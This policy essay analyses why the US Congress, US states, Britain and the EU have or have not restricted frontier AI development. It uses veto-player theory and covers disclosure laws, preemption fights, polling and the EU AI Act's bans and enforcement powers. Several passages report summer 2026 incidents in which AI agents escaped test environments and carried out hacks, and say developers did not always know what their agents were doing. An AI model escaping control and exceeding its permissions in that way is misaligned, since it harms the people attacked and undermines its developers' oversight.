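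The Senate did no better. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) described three Senate AI bills, including the Sanders ban, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the commerce committee had already postponed its work on AI bills in July because its members could not agree on a package. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described only one step as plausible before the election, a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

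Long bills can also stall because they go to many committees. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided most of it into smaller bills. Eleven of these cleared the House science committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Casar's idea of a "skinny bill" makes sense because a one-sentence ban would probably go to only one or two committees.

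### Veto players

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is the best-known general account of why some political systems change their laws less than others. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy, so a change can happen only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law. Tsebelis expects policy to be more stable the more veto players there are, the more their aims differ, and the more united the members of each group are. Adding a veto player whose aims fall between those of the others makes no difference. If one party controls several institutions, they act much like a single veto player.

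A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose AI policy runs from 0, no restraint at all, to 10, a ban on all frontier training, and that current law is at 1. Each player prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal point, x. It will therefore accept anything from 1 up to

2x − 1,

which is as far beyond its ideal as current law falls short of it. If the House's ideal is 6, it would accept even a full ban. The senator whose vote is the sixtieth has an ideal of 4 and would accept anything up to 7. The president's ideal is 2, so he would accept anything up to 3. Only policies between 1 and 3 can pass, and those might include a disclosure law but not a ban. An election that moved the House from 6 to 9 would change nothing, because the president is the one holding the result down.

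The theory fits Congress fairly well. It predicts that large changes will fail in both directions, and Congress has also refused several times to abolish state AI laws, although the industry wanted it to.

State records also give Tsebelis some support, since a smaller share of the states with divided government had enacted AI laws in 2026 by 1 July. Brennen found that 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had done so. Those groups contain 23 and 16 states, which makes 25 of 39. Brennen counted 29 states in all, which leaves four of the 11 states with divided government, or 36%. The numbers are small, and ten legislatures had not finished their sessions.

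International counts fit Tsebelis's theory less well. Stanford HAI found that the United States passed 25 AI laws from 2016 through 2025, the most of any G20 country, while Britain, which has far fewer obstacles to legislation, passed six. But the theory is about significant changes, and most of the American laws were minor.

### A prohibition that passed

The Take It Down Act shows that Congress can enact a short AI prohibition. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim reports it. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025 (Mondaq, *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, As Congress Considers AI Legislation*). The House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump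 signed it on 19 May.

Everyone who could have blocked this law wanted it. Its lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Teenage victims told members of Congress what had happened to them. Meta and other large platforms supported the bill, which required little change from them because they already had rules against such images. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, but they persuaded almost nobody in either party. Even so, the bill failed in the previous Congress and passed only on the second attempt.

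A training ban could copy the form of this statute. The criminal part is self-executing, and an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces the removal duty. But a training ban would face very different opponents, because it would take away the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies. Competition with China was Johnson's first objection to an AI moratorium, but nobody raised it against this statute. Supporters of a training ban also have no victims to bring before a committee, because the catastrophe they want to prevent has not happened.

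Some events could narrow that difference. Members of both parties in Congress introduced bills in response to the escapes of summer 2026, and an incident that killed people would have a much greater effect. Relying on such incidents is an uncomfortable political strategy, especially for people who think the first serious loss of control might leave no chance to respond.

### From California's veto to disclosure laws

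California came closer than Congress to restricting frontier models. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

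The governor could stop the bill even though large majorities had passed it, because overriding his veto would have taken two thirds of each chamber. The Senate had the votes, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 it needed.

Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 proposed transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53, which he signed that September, follows this approach. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1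 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, which is less time than California allows. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

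Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. Developers will have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, as in the other two states, but large developers must also pay outside experts to audit them every year. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could reveal that a company is ignoring its own framework, which the company would be unlikely to report. But the law does not require a company to stop developing a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

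Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to test, and the state does not appear to have fined anyone under it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. Disclosure can become binding because a company can be punished for breaking a promise it has published, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

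All three states probably chose disclosure for the same practical reasons. The leading developers already published safety frameworks, so the laws required little more of them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. A legislature can also require a report without first proving that a model is dangerous. And the governors had made clear what they would sign. Conditional prohibitions had passed the legislatures comfortably, but the governors' objections did more to shape these laws than those votes did.

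None of these laws would do much to stop a company that wanted to continue. A $1 million fine adds a tenth of one per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The laws may still help a later ban, because the reports they produce could supply the evidence that judges and legislators would ask for.

Even a disclosure bill can fail, as one did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed it with the same 10^26 threshold, and it passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A list of veto players would miss this influence, because the president has no formal vote in Utah. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans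 to reintroduce the proposal.

### The fight over preemption

While states wrote these laws, the industry and the Trump administration tried to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

President Trump turned to executive power, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order exempted certain subjects, including child safety. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration needed either a court ruling or a statute.

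It has obtained neither. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the FTC proposed a policy statement asserting that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

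The pressure may still have discouraged states. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier, and the number of states that had enacted one fell from 39 to 29. States also moved towards child safety and data centres, which the order had promised to leave alone. Those subjects were popular anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed. Brennen found no simple relationship between a state's broadband money and whether it legislated.

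Congress returned to preemption with the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training, so the clause would block a state ban on frontier training as well as the new disclosure laws. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI after its release. The clause would expire after three years.

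In exchange, the draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Under that definition, a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a large risk. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

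The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its narrower preemption clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state ban on training falls outside all three, at least on a plain reading. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law. She has not released the full text.

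The two sides still disagreed strongly on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wanted one national standard, while Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Both agreed that AI needs more oversight.

Tsebelis's theory explains much of this dispute. Preempting the states requires a federal statute, and the same veto players who block a ban have so far blocked preemption too. A slow Congress therefore helps supporters of a ban in one way, because California or New York could still try to ban large training runs. A state ban would restrict work only in that state, but it would put the question before the courts.

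### The new Congress and the president

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

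If every Democrat voted for a ban, it would pass the House but would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. The Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. But many Democrats do not support a ban. Trahan, one of the party's leading members on the subject, is working on audits and incident reports.

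President Trump has shown little sign of signing a ban. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. In his June order on advanced AI, he promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". But his administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before it issued that order, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also wants restrictions, and spoke at the same Washington event as Sanders in September. The president could change his mind, but a federal ban will probably have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029, unless something frightening happens first.

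Supporters could try to put a ban into a bill that Congress considers essential, such as the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies, and both chambers overrode him within days. But leaders of both parties normally agree on what goes into the bill, and a disputed ban on a major industry would be among the first things they removed.

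The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, partly because it has sponsors from both parties. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could stop one developer after officials found a specific danger, but the order would not restrict the rest of the industry. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package that could reach the House floor in December. If the bill passes in similar form, the government could use it to halt a frontier project years before Congress is ready to vote for a general ban.

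### Money and voters

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence these votes. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

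Money did not decide the elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The evidence on that last point is mixed, because Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. However, voters may agree that a subject mattered to them when an interviewer names it, even if they would have voted the same way without it. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, so legislators can learn little from the result about support for a ban on training.

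Polls that ask about stopping AI directly usually find more support than opposition:

| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% say never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
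| YouGov for ControlAI, 2025 | Over 2,000 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |

With 2,000 people, random sampling error is only about 2 percentage points either way (0.98/√2,000 ≈ 0.022). The wording of the questions matters much more. The 64% in the second poll combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety, so it counts support for a permanent ban together with support for something closer to Aguirre's licensing rule. The sponsors of the last two polls also campaign for restrictions, and chose questions that suited them. A question that mentioned lost medical discoveries or Chinese competition would probably have drawn less support.

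Even an accurate poll cannot show whether a law will pass, because it counts people who soon forget the subject the same as those who will vote, donate or telephone a senator because of it. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate that April with 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control cared more and were better organised. Supporters of an AI ban face a similar problem, but voters in both parties share their worries, which is an advantage gun control lacked.

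### Britain's missing AI bill

A British government with a majority faces no Senate filibuster or presidential veto, and it can legislate very quickly. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed, in a single day, an act that let ministers take control of British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe. Yet Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although the governing party promised one.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, committed the government to seeking appropriate legislation. No bill followed. Ministers postponed the legislation more than once, partly because of a dispute over AI and copyright, and partly because they did not want to act before the new American administration did. In February 2025 Britain joined the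 United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had signed at a summit in Paris.

In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI bill, but Burnham wants international principles to come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). There are good arguments for and against that order. A British law would reach very little of the industry, but negotiations can take years, and a country that has passed its own law can show others how one might work.

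The British government has been more willing to ban narrower harms. In February 2025 it announced a plan to make it a crime to possess AI tools for generating sexual images of children. As with the Take It Down Act, hardly anyone would defend the activity, and no large company depended on it.

Britain's inaction is consistent with Tsebelis's claim that a change needs the agreement of every veto player. When the government is the only veto player, it can easily pass a ban, but only if it wants one. The British case shows that we can predict little from the theory without knowing what governments want. We can't infer that ministers preferred the existing law just because they kept it, since that reasoning would explain any outcome. Their manifesto is better evidence, and it pointed to regulation. They seem to have wanted an AI law less than they wanted AI investment and good relations with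 Washington. AI companies and the American government have no vote in Parliament, but their response to a British law could put both at risk.

The number of veto players also affects how long a ban would last. A new British government could repeal one as quickly as its predecessor had passed it, and a company might keep its research team together in the hope of a repeal. In the United States, either chamber of Congress could block a repeal, and so could 41 senators or a president whose veto Congress could not override. An American ban would be much harder to repeal as well as to pass, which gives the industry a strong reason to fight it before it becomes law.

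## The EU AI Act: what it bans, what powers it gives and what has been enforced

The European Union's AI Act forbids some kinds of AI and gives a regulator power over frontier models. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed such a law. The Act bans ten practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour and generating sexual images of children. It does not limit the size or capability of the models companies may train. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to take a dangerous model off the European market, but by early December it had only asked developers for information.

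### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by its use. It would ban a few uses, set safety requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use.

After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed for duties on the companies that build models like the one behind it. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral in Paris, and suggested codes of conduct instead. A month later negotiators agreed on binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models. None of the Commission, the Parliament or the Council had proposed banning those models.

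The act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages. The table includes the changes that legislators made in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
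| 2 December 2026 | Two more prohibitions |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

For a year, therefore, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that its AI Office could only engage with companies informally until August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have a longer grace period, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

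The Commission could not fine frontier developers until more than five years after it proposed the Act. Legislators built in part of that delay to give companies time to prepare. A ban on frontier training that took as long would come several generations of models too late.

### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 of the act contains eight original prohibitions and two additions, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Almost all ten prohibitions have a condition or an exception.

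| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
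| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases from online or CCTV images | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data remains legal |
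| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police may search for certain victims and suspects, or act against serious threats, usually with prior authorisation |
| Generating realistic intimate images of a person without consent (new) | A developer that does not intend this is safe if it has adequate safeguards |
| Generating child sexual abuse material (new) | The same, with a further defence for lawful work such as police investigations |

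Nine of the ten prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not training it. The tenth, a rule for police, covers only use. Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or for the developer's own use in the EU.

The Sanders-Casar bill would forbid a company to develop a system that can deceive humans. Article 5 lets the company build such a system, and the company breaks the law only if someone supplies or uses it in a way that deceives people and seriously harms them. This rule is much easier to obey, because companies can keep a system's general abilities and control how the product uses them. But it offers no protection against a model that causes harm before its release.

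The newest prohibitions show that European legislators are reluctant to ban a capability. Legislators added them after an outcry over apps that undress people in photographs, and over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Yet the official introduction to the amending law, published by the Council of the European Union, says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

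A model that can draw both children and naked adults can probably combine the two, so a ban on the capability might outlaw most image generators. Legislators instead banned systems that developers intend to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

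The Sanders-Casar ban on models that can automate AI research would face a similar difficulty. The cases differ, though, because a safeguard that blocks an image at the last moment prevents the harm, while a model that escapes from its developer may also escape the safeguards.

Article 5 is complicated in practice. The Commission's guidelines on its first eight prohibitions run to well over a hundred pages. Breaking Article 5 carries the highest fines in the act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states may add criminal penalties, including prison, but the act does not require them to.

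### Research, testing and internal use

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as testing a medical chatbot on patients. Article 2(6) permanently exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company can therefore train a model with any amount of computing without breaking the act, provided it meets the duties that apply to large models.

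It is less clear whether the act applies when a company finishes a model and uses it only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question but argues that the act covers most internal use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

The argument starts from the difference between a model and a system. The clause that applies the act to companies placing general-purpose models on the market does not mention internal use. But the definition of putting a system into service includes a developer's own use in the EU. A model that works on a company's research needs software that gives it tools, files and permissions, and adding that software makes it a system. According to the act's introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.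 The developer would then owe the same duties as if it had sold the model.

A company could reply by citing the same passage, which exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It could also claim to be doing scientific research. Pistillo answers the second claim by comparing the act with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research and product development differently. Under that law, scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and involve less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a company that uses AI on a large scale to design its next commercial model is developing a product.

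That argument is persuasive where a company sells its models, but it would be harder to apply to a laboratory that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

Geography limits the argument more than the definitions do. American developers do much of their research in California, and a model used there is not in use in the EU. The act also covers systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. A lawyer could argue that a new model sold in Europe is the output of the older model that helped to design it, but this is a stretch, because the act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 is clearer, because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

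### Duties and powers over frontier models

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. The capability test changes as the most advanced models improve, so it does not become outdated the way a fixed threshold does.

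Some duties begin during training. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The developer must assess and reduce the risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It must also use outside experts to test very capable models, monitor them after release and report serious incidents.

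A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign. Under the code, a company may continue to develop a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to a conditional ban on development. But the company makes the assessment itself, and it can leave the code and try to show compliance another way.

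Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers over developers. It can demand documents and information. *Article 92* also lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. *Article 93* lets it "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can face a fine.

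The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission could therefore act quickly in an emergency, although a court would still ask whether withdrawal was proportionate.

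The three strongest measures all concern a model's availability to others. The Commission could keep a model out of Europe, but it has no express power to halt a training run. Withdrawal would achieve little once a developer had published the model's weights.

Even so, the power to demand access is a real change. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. At that time only the British AI Security Institute, which had no legal powers, had tested Mythos directly. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, but its evaluators still have to know what to look for.

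### Whether the fines deter

A developer that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Suppose a company earns $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. The highest possible fine is

0.03 × $68 billion = $2.04 billion,

which the company earns in about 11 days.

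Under the earlier condition, a company obeys if the probability of punishment multiplied by the fine exceeds what it gains by breaking the law. Suppose that a proper risk assessment would delay a new model and cost the company $1.7 billion, a tenth of one quarter's revenue. The maximum fine of $2.04 billion would deter the company from skipping the assessment only if the probability of receiving that fine exceeded about 83% (1.7/2.04). Regulators rarely make punishment that likely or impose the maximum fine.

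Rapid growth weakens the fine further, because the act bases the percentage on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the company earned only a quarter as much that year, the maximum fine falls to $510 million, and the company would break the law even if it were certain to pay that amount.

The power to withdraw a model from the market is a stronger threat than the fine. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it earns $13.6 billion in revenue there each year. Losing six months of those sales would cost it $6.8 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. The loss would be smaller if the company could keep selling older models or saved on computing. Even so, the power to close a market of this size gives a regulator considerable influence over an ordinary commercial decision.

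That influence is limited by how much the European market is worth to the company. A developer that expects superintelligence to earn trillions could give up its European sales and carry on. The act also has no equivalent of the prison terms or forced dissolution that the Sanders-Casar bill would impose on a developer that neglects its duties. The act's sanctions are severe enough to improve how companies test and document their models, as legislators intended, but they would not enforce a ban on training.

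### The first investigations

Several bodies enforce the Act. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises both, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

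Spain created a dedicated AI agency in 2023, and Italy gave market supervision to its cybersecurity agency in 2025, but many other countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. A year later, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate them and give them enough resources. In the same announcement, it gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the prohibitions, 18 months after the first eight took effect. It is therefore too early to know whether regulators will enforce the prohibitions against a large company.

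The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom promote AI research and investment instead of supervising companies. The EU added 38 people before the new powers began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Omnibus requires the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. A few dozen specialists may be enough to supervise five to ten frontier developers if the developers cooperate, but finding a secret training run would be closer to the work of a police force or an intelligence agency.

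The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the office's technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. Regulators often start this way with a new law, and companies may disclose more in a conversation than in a formal reply their lawyers have checked.

The escapes of summer 2026 tested this approach immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According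 to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked leading developers about security and outside testing, and separately questioned more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the first companies targeted were therefore accused of paperwork failures rather than of building something dangerous.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 6 November it asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies had filed reports, but she said they did not always know what their own agents were doing. This is a weakness in any law that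 relies on self-reporting, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine against a model developer or any order to withdraw a model.

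If the Commission opens a case, it will have to deal with the research exemption, because the escapes happened during tests. Some lawyers think the act does not apply to the escapes. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

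The official's view makes practical sense, since a regulator can hardly ignore an attack on European companies because it began in a laboratory, but it is hard to find in the text. The exception for real-world testing covers planned trials that gather data about a system's intended purpose, and nobody planned these attacks. The Commission would do better to rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which covers a model's development as well as its sale. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials may make this argument by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If a tested model was already on sale in Europe, the company would also find it harder to claim an exemption that ends when a model reaches the market.

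A court ruling on this question would matter for a future ban. If judges rule that the existing duties cover work in the laboratory, the EU already has some control over frontier development and could tighten it. If they rule that the duties don't, legislators will have to change Article 2 to regulate development before release.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the act by two years. A Commission spokesman replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Four months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postponed a large part of the act.

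The amendment delayed the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators also weakened a duty on companies to train their staff in AI, and gave existing generators of text and images four more months to start marking their output. They did not delay the Commission's powers over frontier models.

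In the amending law, legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Both reasons are credible, since a manufacturer cannot easily prove that a medical device meets a standard that has not been written, and companies in countries without an authority had nobody to ask. But the companies' letter shows that they also disliked the rules themselves, and the missing standards gave the Commission a more respectable reason to agree to a delay.

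Pressure from European industry and the late standards explain the EU's choice of which rules to postpone better than American pressure does, though the effect of American pressure is harder to assess. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and the Commission had reason to avoid another trade dispute. But if his complaints had been the main cause, the EU would probably have postponed the rules for frontier models, which mostly affect American companies. It instead postponed rules that worried European manufacturers.

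The high-risk rules were delayed because they needed standards, testing bodies and 27 sets of national authorities, and some of these were late. Other detailed regulation could be delayed in the same way. A direct ban needs much less preparation. For example, the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules also added two bans that took effect within five months.

The Omnibus also shows how fast the EU can ban something. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That took eight months, while the original act took more than three years. Some governments still hesitated, including Finland, which warned in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) that adding prohibited practices could complicate and delay the rest of the law. The new bans passed partly because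 companies badly wanted the delayed deadlines that came with them.

### The act as a model for a ban

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite Article 5 as proof that a large democratic union can forbid kinds of AI before they become common. Its prohibitions apply to foreign companies as well as European ones. Some threatened existing businesses, including firms that sold emotion recognition to employers and firms that built databases of faces from photographs on the internet. Legislators banned some practices before harm occurred, and they added to the list when a new harm appeared.

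Sceptics can reply that Article 5 bans only what nobody powerful wants to build. The rule on live biometric identification supports this view. The Parliament wanted a complete ban in public places, but national governments wanted their police to have the technology and obtained exceptions for finding victims, preventing threats and investigating serious crimes. The new rules on sexual images affect large AI companies but let them keep their image generators if they add safeguards. After Mistral and the French government objected to strict rules for general-purpose models, the EU settled on duties that Mistral could accept.

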